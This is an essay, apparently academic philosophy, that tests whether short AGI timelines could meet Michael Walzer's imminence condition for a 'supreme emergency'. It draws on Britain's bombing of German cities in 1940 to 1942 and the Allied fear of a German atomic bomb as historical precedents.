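# Short AGI timelines and the imminence condition for a supreme emergency

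## What Walzer means by a danger that is close

In the ethics of war, a supreme emergency is a danger so grave and so close that a political community may override the rights of innocent people to survive. Winston Churchill used the phrase to describe Britain's position in 1939, and the American political philosopher Michael Walzer later developed it into a doctrine. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) holds that people fighting a just war may break its most basic rule, the ban on attacking civilians, only when they face a danger that is both horrifying and imminent.

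People now also talk of imminent danger in connection with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Some forecasters expect AGI within a few years, and some writers argue that the first state to get it could take over the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how the belief that a race with China is already under way has taken hold in the United States. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. If AGI is only a few years away, does a rival's AI programme put a country in a supreme emergency? Work on AGI races seems not to have discussed Walzer's criterion, so any answer has to start from what he wrote about war.

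### The ban and the exemption

Walzer begins with the right not to be attacked, which everyone has at first and which people lose by bearing arms or by making what soldiers need in order to fight. An army may bomb workers in a tank factory while they are at work, but not workers in a food plant, even one that packs only army rations, because people need food in peacetime too. He uses "innocent" as a technical term for people who have done nothing to lose this right.

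The ban is on aiming at such people. It cannot cover every act that kills them, or nobody could fight anywhere except in deserts and at sea. For deaths that soldiers foresee but do not intend, Walzer borrows the principle of double effect from Catholic moral theology and tightens it. In the older version, soldiers may cause such deaths if the attack is a legitimate act of war, if they aim only at the military target, and if the attack does enough good to compensate for the harm. Walzer adds that they must also try to reduce the harm and accept risk to themselves to do so. His model is Frank Richards, a First World War soldier who shouted a warning into French cellars before throwing in his bombs, even though any Germans inside might have come out firing. Walzer thinks decent soldiering requires this.

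Walzer lists four answers to the question of what a country may do if it will lose to someone like Hitler by keeping the ban. It can throw the rules aside, loosen them gradually as the justice of its cause grows (which he calls the sliding scale), keep them whatever happens, or keep them until catastrophe is imminent and then break them outright. He defends the last of these, with the maxim "do justice unless the heavens are (really) about to fall". The sliding scale allows a country a little more licence with each increase in the stakes, whereas Walzer's view allows it none during years of mounting danger and then a great deal at once. On his view, then, it matters a great deal exactly when catastrophe becomes imminent.

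Even in a supreme emergency, the victims keep their rights, and leaders who override those rights carry the guilt. Critics have called this inconsistent with Walzer's own attacks on utilitarianism and on terrorism by groups without a state. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends him on the ground that the exemption is narrow, open only to a nation fighting a just war and trying to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, goes further and denies that Walzer was proposing any change to the laws of war. On his reading, Walzer is thinking aloud, responsibly, about what happens when the stakes rise so high that the ordinary restraints stop being viable. If Waldron is right, the chapter doesn't contain a threshold that an official could apply.

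### Two criteria, and how each can crowd out the other

Walzer's doctrine has two criteria, how close the danger is and what kind of danger it is, and a supreme emergency must meet both. He describes the cases that fail as "close but not serious, serious but not close." His standard for seriousness is Nazism, whose victory he thought would be immeasurably awful. Losing an ordinary war would not qualify, but he is inclined to say, with some hesitation, that a threat to enslave or exterminate a single nation would.

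Walzer worries that people will treat the closeness of a danger as enough by itself to establish a supreme emergency. Nations at war rarely agree on how serious their dangers are, but anyone can see when a front is collapsing. So they fall back on what he calls the back-to-the-wall argument, which holds that any means are permitted once conventional resistance is hopeless. His example is a 1932 passage in which the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that no treaty against bombing would hold in war, because a man with his back to the wall will use whatever weapon he has.

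Walzer thinks Baldwin is wrong about both the man and the state. People do not always strike at bystanders to save themselves, and we often say that they have a duty to accept the risk, even of death. For a state, the answer depends on what defeat would bring, which might be a small loss of territory, a heavy indemnity, or the murder of millions. A government's back is to the wall in each case, but only the worst could begin to justify killing the innocent.

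Arguments about AGI seem more prone to the opposite mistake. The harm that people describe, permanent domination by a hostile power, is so large that they can overlook the need to show that it is near. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is a claim about the stakes and gives no date. Walzer did not have this mistake in mind, but his two-part test also rules it out. Even if a rival with an overwhelming lead in AI would be as horrifying as he requires, it would still be necessary to show that the danger is close.

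Walzer applied the test strictly, even against Nazi Germany. In the first months of the war Churchill, then in charge of the Royal Navy, wanted to mine the coastal waters of neutral Norway to cut off Germany's supply of ore, and he justified the plan by appealing to supreme emergency. Walzer rejects this justification. Nobody doubted what the Nazis were, and within months Britain did come close to disaster. But the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, the British still had full confidence in their navy, and Churchill himself did not see the disaster coming. Walzer says we have to stand beside Churchill and think as he did at the time. It appears to follow that leaders must judge closeness on the evidence they have, and that a danger may not have been imminent for them even if hindsight shows it was only months away. If so, later events would not by themselves vindicate an early alarm.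 Leaders would also have reason to take forecasts seriously, since a forecast is evidence they can have beforehand.

Walzer also holds that a supreme emergency does not permit breaking the rules of war while other means of fighting and winning are available. He describes the decision as a wager of a definite crime against an immeasurable evil, and says that if another way has even a reasonable chance of working, the leader must bet on that instead. He declines to put a probability on the wager, but says Britain's decision to bomb German cities was easier to justify the more certain a German victory looked without the bombing. He also expects the leader to have studied the case as closely as possible, taken the best advice, looked for alternatives, and formed a view of the danger that is neither hysterical nor self-serving.

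The wager must also be against a danger that someone else is creating. Walzer contrasts the British argument of 1940 with the American defence of the bombing of Hiroshima. The British could argue that if they did not act, the enemy would do something terrible. In his view, the Americans were arguing that if they did not drop the bomb, they themselves would do something terrible, by continuing to burn cities and by invading. He does not count that as a supreme emergency, because the Americans were creating the danger they invoked. Someone who argues that a country must race because racing has made the world so dangerous would face the same objection.

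### How near is near?

Walzer does not say in his chapter on supreme emergency how many days or months count as close. His model emergency, Britain's from 1940 to 1942, lasted two years, which fits poorly with the everyday sense of "imminent" as "any moment now".

Walzer comes closest to stating a duration in the chapter of *Just and Unjust Wars* on when a state may strike first, where he writes, "I cannot specify a time span". Because the remark is about how wars may begin, it does not settle which rules a state already at war may break. It is still suggestive, since he goes on to describe a span in which a state can still make choices but already feels constrained.

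So "imminent" could mean several things, and Walzer never separates them. At least three readings have some claim on his text.

In the plainest sense, nearness in time, a danger is imminent if the harm will come soon. A hurricane that will reach the coast tomorrow morning is imminent in this sense. Nobody has to intend the harm, and it doesn't matter whether anyone can still do something about it.

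On another reading, the threat under way, a danger is imminent if the adversary has committed itself to the harm and is carrying it out. Burglars who start drilling into a bank vault on Friday may not reach the money until Sunday, but the theft is under way on Friday. In the chapter on striking first, Walzer similarly compares a threatened state to a person hunted by an enemy who has announced that he means to kill or injure him, and says that the hunted person is allowed to surprise the hunter.

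On another reading, a danger is imminent if the last chance to prevent it is about to pass, even if the harm itself comes later. If the last ferry leaves an island on Friday and a hurricane arrives the following Wednesday, the islanders' deadline is Friday. Walzer gives this reading some support when he says that we must keep the rules until "the very last minute", which sounds like the last minute in which we can still act. The law of self-defence between individuals raises the same puzzle. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019), a law review article, asks why the law should also require an attack to be imminent if force is, by assumption, the only way to ward it off, and argues for dropping the requirement.

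When a man is already swinging a knife, all the readings agree, so there is no need to choose between them. With AGI, they can disagree. A rival might be two years from having AGI and have no plan to use it against anybody. Its AGI would be near in time, but no threat would be under way, and whether this was the last chance to act would depend on what others could still do once the rival had it. Or AGI might be fifteen years off, but a lead in chips gained this year might be impossible to make up. Then the last chance to act might be now, even though the harm is far off. By itself, a forecast of when AGI will arrive bears on nearness in time and on very little else.

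### The claim about AGI, link by link

People who speak of losing the race to AGI are usually compressing several claims into one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, who oppose racing, set out the assumptions behind the case for it: that AGI is technically feasible soon, that controlling it while competitors do not would bring a decisive advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other actor is racing or probably will. Turned into a claim about a supreme emergency, the case looks like this:

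1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. The rival gets it first.
3. The rival's lead becomes decisive.
4. The rival uses that lead to coerce or attack others.
5. Nothing short of the extreme measure can stop it.

The last two links are not on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's list. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat an opposing state with a decisive advantage as a grave threat in itself, whether or not it goes on to spread its rule. That may be right about how grave the threat is, but it doesn't establish that the threat is close. A state that could dominate others but does not is, so far, a serious danger but not a close one. The first added link is therefore a separate claim about the state using its advantage. The second is Walzer's own condition about other means.

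Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define AGI as systems that can act on their own over long periods in pursuit of complex goals, and that match the most competent humans in every cognitive capacity and domain. Rendall and colleagues require only that AGI match such people on most cognitive tasks. AI could meet the second definition years before it meets the first. Forecasters' definitions vary at least as much, so a date for AGI means little unless the definition is given too.

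Transformative AI is any AI that changes economic or military power on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not it meets a definition of AGI. Rendall and colleagues think that AGI could have consequences on that scale or larger. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change anything. The looser notion matters because a rival might not need full AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a race could be for any AI powerful enough to give a decisive advantage.

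That advantage is called a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who literally meant enough superiority, in technology and other things, to achieve complete domination of the world. They grant for most of their argument that AGI would confer this advantage, but later question whether a lead of realistic size would confer it.

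The claim depends on all five links, and any of them can fail, which is easy to miss in the slogan. For illustration, if someone gave each link an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it held, the whole claim would have about a 33 per cent chance of being true. A one-in-three chance of a horror on Walzer's scale is still serious, and he never asked for certainty. But it is much lower than the confidence someone might feel on being 80 per cent sure of each link.

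Each link also takes time, so the delays add up. If AGI is two years away and the rival would need five more to turn it into usable power over others, the harm is seven years away. People who infer "danger soon" from "AGI soon" assume that there is no delay between AGI and the harm, usually without arguing for it. On the last-chance reading, they may not need to argue for it if they can show that the lead becomes irreversible early. People who expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, believe something like this. They think that once the loop starts, both AGI and a decisive advantage are close.

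### Where the doctrine fits badly

Walzer wrote the exemption for states already at war. It suspends rules about how to fight so that a state can avert defeat in that war. The United States and China are at peace. A government at peace that wants to use force against a rival's AI programme has to justify starting a war, and Walzer has a separate test for that, which excludes merely preventive attacks.

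In his chapter on nuclear deterrence, Walzer considers two powers that are not fighting but threaten to destroy each other's cities, and he writes that "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition". So he did not think that an emergency requires a shooting war. On the text alone, I think this does little to help someone who wants to extend the doctrine to AGI.

 

In that chapter Walzer excuses a threat, which he calls immoral but bloodless, and he stresses that it injures nobody so long as it works. The adversary he imagines already has the bomb, whereas the rival in the AGI argument does not yet have AGI. The extension also weakens the imminence condition. If an emergency can last for decades, requiring the danger to be close no longer excludes much, and the doctrine begins to resemble the sliding scale that Walzer built it to replace.

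Peace also makes it harder to meet the condition that no other means are available. Britain in 1940 could not negotiate its way to safety, but two states at peace can still bargain, inspect, deter and trade. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, offers most of the benefits expected from a race at much lower risk. They may be too hopeful, but an advocate of extreme measures would still have to show that these options had failed or could not work in time. Waldron also raises the possibility that a state's enemies may invoke supreme emergency too. If American fear of a Chinese lead created an emergency, Chinese fear of an American lead presumably would as well.

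The other mismatch is in what people want the emergency to excuse. Walzer's exemption covers deliberate attacks on innocent people, while advocates of a race mostly want fewer rules on AI companies and fewer delays for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe racing as a willingness to give up some safety for a competitive edge. Racing in this sense puts innocent people at risk, possibly very many of them, without deliberately targeting them.

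On Walzer's account, imposing a risk falls under double effect and the duty to take due care, and is easier to justify than intentional killing. In his domestic example, a gas company working under a street owes the residents strict safety standards, but it may relax them without violating anyone's rights if the work is urgently needed to prevent an imminent explosion one street away. Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, similarly allows leaders in a supreme emergency to take greater risks with enemy civilians, so long as they attack only military targets and foresee but do not intend the deaths. Neu, in *The supreme emergency of war*, rejects the distinction between intended and foreseen killing that both rely on. He argues that anyone with moral reasons to act in a way that will foreseeably kill innocent people is already in a supreme emergency,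 whether or not the deaths are intended.

If Walzer and Bellamy are right, advocates of a race do not need to prove a supreme emergency, because they are asking for less than the exemption grants. They must still satisfy the proportionality clause of double effect, and the risks that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to a race include catastrophes that kill at least 100 million people. Walzer's version of double effect also requires those who impose a risk to keep reducing it, which is hard to reconcile with treating safety work as an obstacle to speed. Some measures that a state might take against a rival go well beyond relaxing standards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states that fear falling behind to consider sabotage and even missile strikes on data centres, and the stricter test of supreme emergency seems right for those measures.

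How close the danger is matters under either test. The gas company may cut corners because the explosion next door is imminent. If its engineers expected the pipe to fail within a few years, they would have time to do the work properly.

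## Britain from 1940 to 1942

Walzer draws his idea of a close danger from one case. Germany defeated France in June 1940, and for the next two years its armies were winning almost everywhere. In his view, Britain was in a supreme emergency that whole time. During those years the British government gradually shifted from trying to hit particular factories to bombing cities. Walzer defends the beginning of this campaign and condemns the rest. By his figures, the whole campaign killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000.

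### From factories to cities

Britain's bombing policy changed in small steps, and their dates matter because Walzer's defence works only if Britain was bombing cities while the danger was still close. Harmon (1991) traces the change through cabinet minutes and air force directives in *Are We Beasts?*. On 12 May 1940, two days after Germany attacked France and the Low Countries, Churchill concluded in the war cabinet that earlier scruples about bombing Germany itself no longer bound the government. Three days later, ministers still restricted the bombers to "suitable military objectives". The orders of June 1940 required crews to identify a target and aim at it, and forbade indiscriminate bombing.

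In July 1940, with France out of the war, Churchill decided that Britain could win only by bombing Germany. He wrote that Britain had no army able to beat Germany on the continent and that the blockade had failed. He thought that if Hitler was repulsed, or never tried to invade, he would turn east and nobody could stop him. Churchill wrote that Hitler could be brought down by "an absolutely devastating, exterminating attack by our very heavy bombers".

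German bombs first fell on central London in late August, and Churchill sent bombers to Berlin the next night. Walzer mentions one scholar's suggestion that Churchill was trying to provoke raids on London to take the pressure off the air force's bases. In September the Germans began a two-month campaign against the city that killed 14,000 civilians. Under new British directives in October, crews who could not find their target could bomb any other suitable one, and were sent at night against built-up areas with many military targets. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, Bomber Command told its crews simply to aim at the centre of a city. Britain made its first area attack on a city, Mannheim, in December.

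Walzer treats the November order as the decision to bomb cities. Harmon puts the real change later, saying that factories, transport centres, submarine pens and invasion barges remained the main targets, and usually the only ones, throughout 1940 and 1941.

The bombers were mostly missing these targets. The air force had switched to flying at night because it was losing about a tenth of the force on a typical daylight mission. A 1941 study found that only about two-thirds of the aircraft that set out managed to attack at all, and only a third of those, or roughly one in five of the total, dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. A circle of that radius covers more than 75 square miles. Walzer thinks that once the British knew this, they could no longer honestly describe dead civilians as a side effect of attacking a factory, since the raid would most likely leave the factory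 standing.

The government made the people in the cities the target of the offensive rather than calling it off. According to The Independent, the Chief of the Air Staff, Sir Charles Portal, directed on 14 February 1942 that operations should now focus on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. Crews were to aim at built-up areas rather than targets such as dockyards or aircraft factories. Arthur Harris took over Bomber Command just over a week later. At the end of March his crews attacked the old port of Lübeck, which the planners had chosen because it was vulnerable.

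Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, supplied the calculations in a 1942 minute. He thought the bombers could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943 if they concentrated on working-class districts, and that this would break people's spirit. Henry Tizard, another scientist advising the government, doubted that it would happen so fast, and told Cherwell in *Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell, 20/4/42* (Tizard, 1942) that the policy could not be decisive before the middle of 1943.

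In July 1942 Churchill said that when Britain was fighting alone, its plan for winning had been to shatter Germany by bombing. Since then, he said, the Russians had done enormous damage to the German army and the United States had joined the war, which had "rendered other possibilities open". Walzer concludes that the emergency was over and the bombing of cities should have stopped. Churchill, however, thought it would be a mistake to give up the original plan, and most of the German civilians who died in the raids died after this point. The argument for the later raids was that they would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer considers this an ordinary utilitarian argument that does not excuse killing the innocent.

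### The wager

Walzer defends the early raids as a wager of a definite crime against an immeasurable evil. He asks us to imagine ourselves in Churchill's place and to suppose that the chance of ever defeating Germany falls steeply unless the bombers attack cities. He acknowledges that this is a supposition. Churchill had claimed in September 1940 that the bombers alone offered the means of victory, and Walzer replies that nobody was entitled to be that certain.

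Walzer puts no figures on these chances, and he is not sure that the moral argument would change unless the figures were very different. He says only that the decision to bomb was more justifiable "the more certain a German victory appeared to be" without the bombing.

This remark covers only half of what the wager requires. A leader has to believe both that the danger is great and that the crime will reduce it a lot. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of a German victory is 90 per cent without the bombing and 89 per cent with it, disaster is almost certain either way, and it would be hard to defend killing thousands of people for one percentage point. If the chances are instead 40 per cent and 10 per cent, disaster is less likely but the case for bombing is much stronger. Walzer's remark is about the chance without the bombing, while his supposition that the bombing makes a radical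 difference is about the gap between the two chances.

Bellamy objects that nobody can tell whether a supreme emergency measure was useful until afterwards, so the exemption cannot guide a leader at the time. Walzer answers that a wager is not an experiment, and that even a leader who bets on the crime and wins may have committed it unnecessarily. A leader can still act on the best evidence available.

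But Churchill's evidence about the bombing was discouraging. In 1917, as minister of munitions, he had written that air attacks were unlikely to terrorise a civilian population into surrender, because German raids had roused the British. By early 1942 he had warned his staff in writing that the bomber was "not decisive", only a formidable way of injuring the enemy. He also had the accuracy study. So by the time civilian morale became the primary target, he seems to have doubted that the gap between *p* and *q* was very large. The wager fits his thinking in the summer of 1940 much better than it fits the policy of 1942.

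Walzer says that a German victory looked both more or less certain and "very close". These are separate claims, since a disaster can be likely without being near, or the reverse. He thinks the disaster Britain faced was both, and he doesn't say how much of one could make up for a lack of the other. Anyone applying his doctrine to a forecast will need an answer to that, because a forecast usually gives a probability spread over several years.

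### What made the danger close

Walzer does not list the features of 1940 that made the danger close, but his account and the history suggest some.

Britain was already at war, and Germany was already doing to other countries what the British feared for themselves. Overy (2024) points out in *Battle of Britain* that by the summer of 1940 nine European states, or ten counting Danzig, had failed to prevent German occupation. Hitler had been open about what he wanted, and he had armies in the field to pursue it. His conquests had already shown the British that he would use his power if he had it.

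Harmon notes that Britain depended partly on imported food, so German submarines might have defeated it without an invasion. The government also worried that weaker neutral countries would drift into a patched-up peace with Hitler.

After Germany drove the British army off the continent at Dunkirk, Bomber Command was Britain's only offensive weapon, since the navy could not reach the German interior. Walzer admits that the British probably used it partly because they had it. He also admits that they could have postponed the offensive until conditions improved, and that there was considerable pressure within the military to do so. Other commanders wanted the bombers to support ground troops. Harris resisted because he believed that destroying cities, rather than supporting troops, could stop Hitler.

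If imminence means that a threat is under way, Britain's situation is about as clear a case as history offers. It is less clear if imminence means nearness in time, since nobody could say when defeat would come. The way Walzer marks the end of the emergency suggests that he was also thinking about what Britain could still do. In July 1942 Germany was no less hostile than before, and its armies were advancing again in Russia, but according to Churchill, Britain now had other ways to win.

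If an emergency ends once there are other ways of winning, though, it is not obvious why this one lasted until July 1942. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and the United States entered the war that December, both before the directive of February 1942. A defender of Walzer can say that having allies did not guarantee that they would hold out. Harmon reports that the British were afraid Russia would make a separate peace, as it had in the First World War, and only time could show that it would not. That is a reasonable defence of the date, but the policy that made civilians the main target still began only five months before the emergency ended, when the danger was arguably already receding.

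### Had the danger already receded?

Several critics think Walzer has the history wrong. *Area Bombing in World War II* (1983) judges his reconstruction of Britain's situation inadequate. Bellamy says more specifically that Britain survived 1940 and 1941 because the German air force failed to win control of the skies, and that the bombing of German cities had nothing to do with it. Overy similarly credits the air battle with preventing invasion and conquest. Hitler put off the invasion in September 1940, before Bomber Command told its crews to aim at city centres. If the danger was invasion, it had begun to recede before that order and had receded a long way by 1942.

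Bellamy adds that Germany never massed an army to invade, and that if it had, bombing German cities would not have weakened it. The first claim may be too strong, since Harmon lists invasion barges among the air force's targets. The second is hard to dispute. The raids on cities might have achieved other things, but they were no defence against an army crossing the Channel.

The best reply is that Walzer has in mind the danger of a Nazi triumph, and an invasion of Britain was only one possible part of that. When Churchill argued for the bombers in July 1940, he allowed that Hitler might never try to invade. Walzer also asks us to judge leaders by what they knew, and in the autumn of 1940 the British could not know that the invasion would never come. This reply seems right as a reading of Walzer, but it stretches the idea of closeness. A Nazi triumph that might take years, and that Britain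 could not see how to prevent, is close in a much weaker sense than an invasion fleet waiting for good weather.

Bellamy reads "imminent" more strictly. He requires a danger that is present and real, not just feared in the future, and that leaves leaders with no alternative. He thinks Britain did have alternatives, or would have had them if its air force had made different choices. Hugh Trenchard, who led the force after the First World War, had spent two decades preparing it to attack industry and civilians. John Slessor, a wing commander who lectured to the army's staff college in the early 1930s, wanted to use aircraft against an enemy army's supply lines, transport and headquarters. The American air force did this with great effect just before the Normandy landings in 1944. Bellamy argues that if Slessor had been in charge, ministers would not have had to choose between bombing civilians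 and doing little. He also says it is untrue that Britain stood alone in 1940, since Australia, Canada, India and others were helping.

However, Churchill had to fight with the forces he had, whatever promoting Slessor in 1931 might have changed. Crews who missed by more than five miles also probably could not have cut many supply lines. Bellamy's argument is stronger as a criticism of the people who made the earlier decisions. A state has a much weaker excuse for lacking alternatives if it never built any than if an enemy destroyed them.

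Igor Primoratz, a philosopher who defends a narrower version of the exemption, also rejects the example. In *Das bombardement Deutscher städte im Zweiten Weltkrieg*, Primoratz (2008) concludes that every attempt to justify the bombing fails, including the appeal to supreme emergency. In *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, Primoratz (2010) defends the structure of Walzer's view but gives up the example. He also places Britain's predicament in early 1942, when he says the government feared an impending defeat. By then, the emergency as Walzer dates it was in its last months. Primoratz's date coincides with the directive on civilian morale, but falls after the period when Britain had no great ally.

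In the same article, Primoratz discusses the philosopher Stephen Nathanson's worry that people will see any urgent threat as a supreme emergency. Nathanson's example is the American reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which many people experienced as a threat to their civilisation even though the danger fell far short of Walzer's standard. Primoratz replies that people can misapply any moral rule. Lund, who defends Walzer, relies on the exemption being narrow. Both replies are fair, but the British case shows how hard it is to keep the exemption narrow in practice. Historians with access to the documents still disagree about when the danger was close, and ministers had to decide without knowing how the war would go.

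### What British leaders thought they were doing

Walzer's account also assumes that the people who ordered the bombing did so because they thought they were in an emergency. Some of the evidence supports this. On 13 May 1940 Churchill told the House of Commons that without victory there would be no survival for Britain, its empire or what the empire stood for. Harmon thinks Churchill wanted people to judge the start of strategic bombing in light of the danger Britain faced. Harmon concludes that area bombing was a tragic necessity for much of the war, given how imprecise the Allies' weapons were.

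British leaders also had many reasons for bombing, good or bad, that didn't depend on defeat being close. At the cabinet meeting of 12 May, ministers broadly agreed that retaliation for what Germany had done was just. Churchill wanted to raise spirits at home and to show neutral countries that Britain could hurt Germany. After June 1941 he also wanted to keep Stalin in the war. In August 1942, a month after his remark about other possibilities, he told Stalin in Moscow that Britain regarded German morale as a military target and would show no mercy.

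In a 1941 poll that Walzer cites, demand for revenge was highest in rural northern areas that the Germans had barely bombed. About three-quarters of people there wanted reprisal raids, compared with 45 per cent in central London.

The government never openly admitted that it was aiming at civilians. Ministers said publicly that they were attacking industry and that the damage to homes was a by-product, and opinion surveys as late as 1944 found that most people in Britain believed this. The concealment could mean that ministers did not think of the raids as a crime they had to commit, or that they did and were afraid to say so. The private record slightly favors the first reading. Harmon finds plenty of controversy over the 1942 policy but little recorded discussion of its morality. Leaders who believed they were breaking a basic rule to prevent a horror would probably have argued about it,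 at least among themselves.

They had time to argue. Brian Orend, another critic whom Primoratz discusses, compares a nation in a supreme emergency to an animal in mortal terror, which grabs at any means of survival and so deserves to be excused. Primoratz answers that governments decide to bomb cities in committees, where people exchange written arguments and anyone who behaved like a terrified animal would be excluded. This seems clearly true of Britain. So a danger can be imminent in Walzer's sense and still leave months or years to think. But people who have time to think also have time to look for alternatives, which makes it harder for them to claim there were none.

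By Walzer's own account, the danger made bombing cities permissible for two years at most, but the British continued for nearly three years after that. *Area Bombing in World War II* faults Walzer for overlooking what happens when a politician defeats an evil regime by starting an immoral practice that then becomes normal. Walzer himself calls the British decision the crucial precedent for the firebombing of Tokyo and for the atomic bombs.

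### Two years, then and now

The shortest forecasts also put AGI about two years away. The comparison is inexact, because Britain's emergency lasted two years and, for all anyone knew, the decisive defeat could have come early in that time, whereas the forecasts estimate how long it will be before AGI arrives. Still, the British were planning beyond the next few weeks. Cherwell's plan was supposed to produce results by 1943, and Tizard thought even that was too soon to expect them. A policy that slow makes sense only if defeat would take at least as long to arrive. If Walzer can call such a danger close, then the AI claim can't be rejected just because two years is too long.

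Other features of 1940 are harder to find in the AI case. Germany was at war with Britain and had already overrun much of Europe, whereas a state does not attack anyone by training AI models. The British could infer what a German victory would mean from what the Germans were doing in Poland and elsewhere. A forecast of AGI gives at most a date for a capability, with no evidence of what its owner intends. The German army and air force also already existed, but an AGI that could dominate other countries does not yet exist, so forecasters have to show that there will be such a weapon at all, as well as when.

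Britain had lost its main ally and its foothold on the continent before it turned to bombing cities, yet critics say it still had alternatives. Someone who compares a rival's AI programme to the summer of 1940 would have to say which alternatives have already failed and what the rival is already doing that resembles an attack.

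## The feared German atomic bomb, 1939 to 1944

Britain in 1940 faced armies and aircraft that already existed. In the same years, a group of physicists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, a weapon that did not yet exist. They had to judge how far a rival had got with a new technology, so their case is a closer precedent for an alarm about AGI. Walzer discusses them briefly in *Just and Unjust Wars* and holds that they faced "their own supreme emergency" until November 1944, when the Allies learned how little the Germans had achieved, but the project the physicists had set in motion continued.

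The case raises three easily confused questions: whether Germany was close to building a bomb, whether it was reasonable to believe that it was, and what that belief justified.

### How the fear grew

On 2 August 1939, a month before the war began, Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that physicists would almost certainly achieve a nuclear chain reaction in uranium soon (Einstein, 1939, *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*). He thought it "much less certain" that this would lead to powerful bombs, and warned that such bombs might be too heavy to carry by air.

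Einstein's letter gave two pieces of evidence about Germany. The country had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior official in its foreign ministry worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. Einstein did not claim that Germany was building a bomb or say when it might have one. He asked for a go-between for the government and the physicists, a secure supply of ore, and help paying for university experiments. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), an essay that compares the atomic scientists with people who work on AGI today, describes the letter as advocating a Manhattan Project, which seems too strong.

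The argument became more urgent in 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, worked out how a bomb could be made. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), they said they had no information that anyone else had thought of it, but because the theory was all in print, they found it "quite conceivable that Germany is, in fact, developing this weapon". They thought this would be hard to check, because a uranium separation plant could be too small to attract attention. They suggested investigating German uranium purchases and locating the Munich chemist Klaus Clusius, because he had invented the best separation method.

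They also warned that it would be too late for Britain to start work on a bomb once Germany was known to have one, because separating enough uranium would take several months even in the most favourable circumstances. If they were right, Britain had to start before anybody could prove that the threat existed. This is an early version of the argument from a last chance to act.

American fear of a German bomb peaked in the middle of 1942, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data. That June the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany, and the first American bombs were not due until 1944.

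Six months later Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, sent a calmer estimate to the Vice President, the Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff. The committee he wrote for thought it highly improbable that Germany could use an atomic bomb in 1943, but entirely possible that Germany was "six months or a year ahead" (Bush 1942, *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*). It expected American production to start around the end of 1944, so a rival with a year's lead would have been about a year away from a bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that many people believed Germany might have as much as a two-year lead.

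Bush's committee knew that Germany had begun atomic research in 1939. It also knew that after conquering Norway, the Germans had increased production at a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material useful in reactors, and shipped the output to Germany. But the committee said it did not know how much progress the Germans had made, and it called comparisons between the American and German programmes "nearly pure speculation".

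### What Germany was doing

Germany was not trying to build a bomb on any serious scale. Belfield dates Hitler's decision against a bomb programme to June 1942, the month of Compton's warning. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany was also short of materials and workers, which it needed for other weapons. Belfield adds that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere.

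The Germans continued modest research on reactors. This work was relevant to a bomb because a reactor can produce plutonium, but Wellerstein says that building a weapon this way would have required a much greater effort than Germany was making. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* says the Germans never organised the work into a large industrial programme.

Germany was not close to having a bomb. Even if Hitler had ordered a crash programme in the summer of 1942 and his experts' timetable had held, the bomb would have arrived between mid-1945 and mid-1946. Germany surrendered in May 1945. In 1940 and 1941, however, the outcome was more open than this suggests. Wellerstein says the United States and Germany were in similar positions until 1942, when the United States decided to go beyond research and Germany, at almost the same time, decided not to.

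### What the Allies found out

The Americans started to build before they had tried hard to find out whether they were in a race. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did not set up a dedicated intelligence group on enemy atomic work until late 1943. The British had better sources, including Paul Rosbaud, a chemist at a scientific publishing house in Germany who spied for them. By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress towards a bomb. They could trace Heisenberg's movements more easily than they would have expected if he were building one, and they saw no sign of industrial work on the scale needed.

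Groves was unwilling to rely on this. In January 1944 he wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, a senior British officer, agreeing that a German atomic attack was unlikely. But he pointed to repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material, and to its scientists' early interest in the problem. He said somebody would have to explain these facts away before the Allies could safely disregard the danger.

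In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of them that it had been in a serious race "in the early part of this effort". Bush, who was at the June meeting, thought the Americans were probably well ahead by then, because Allied bombers had been hitting German industry.

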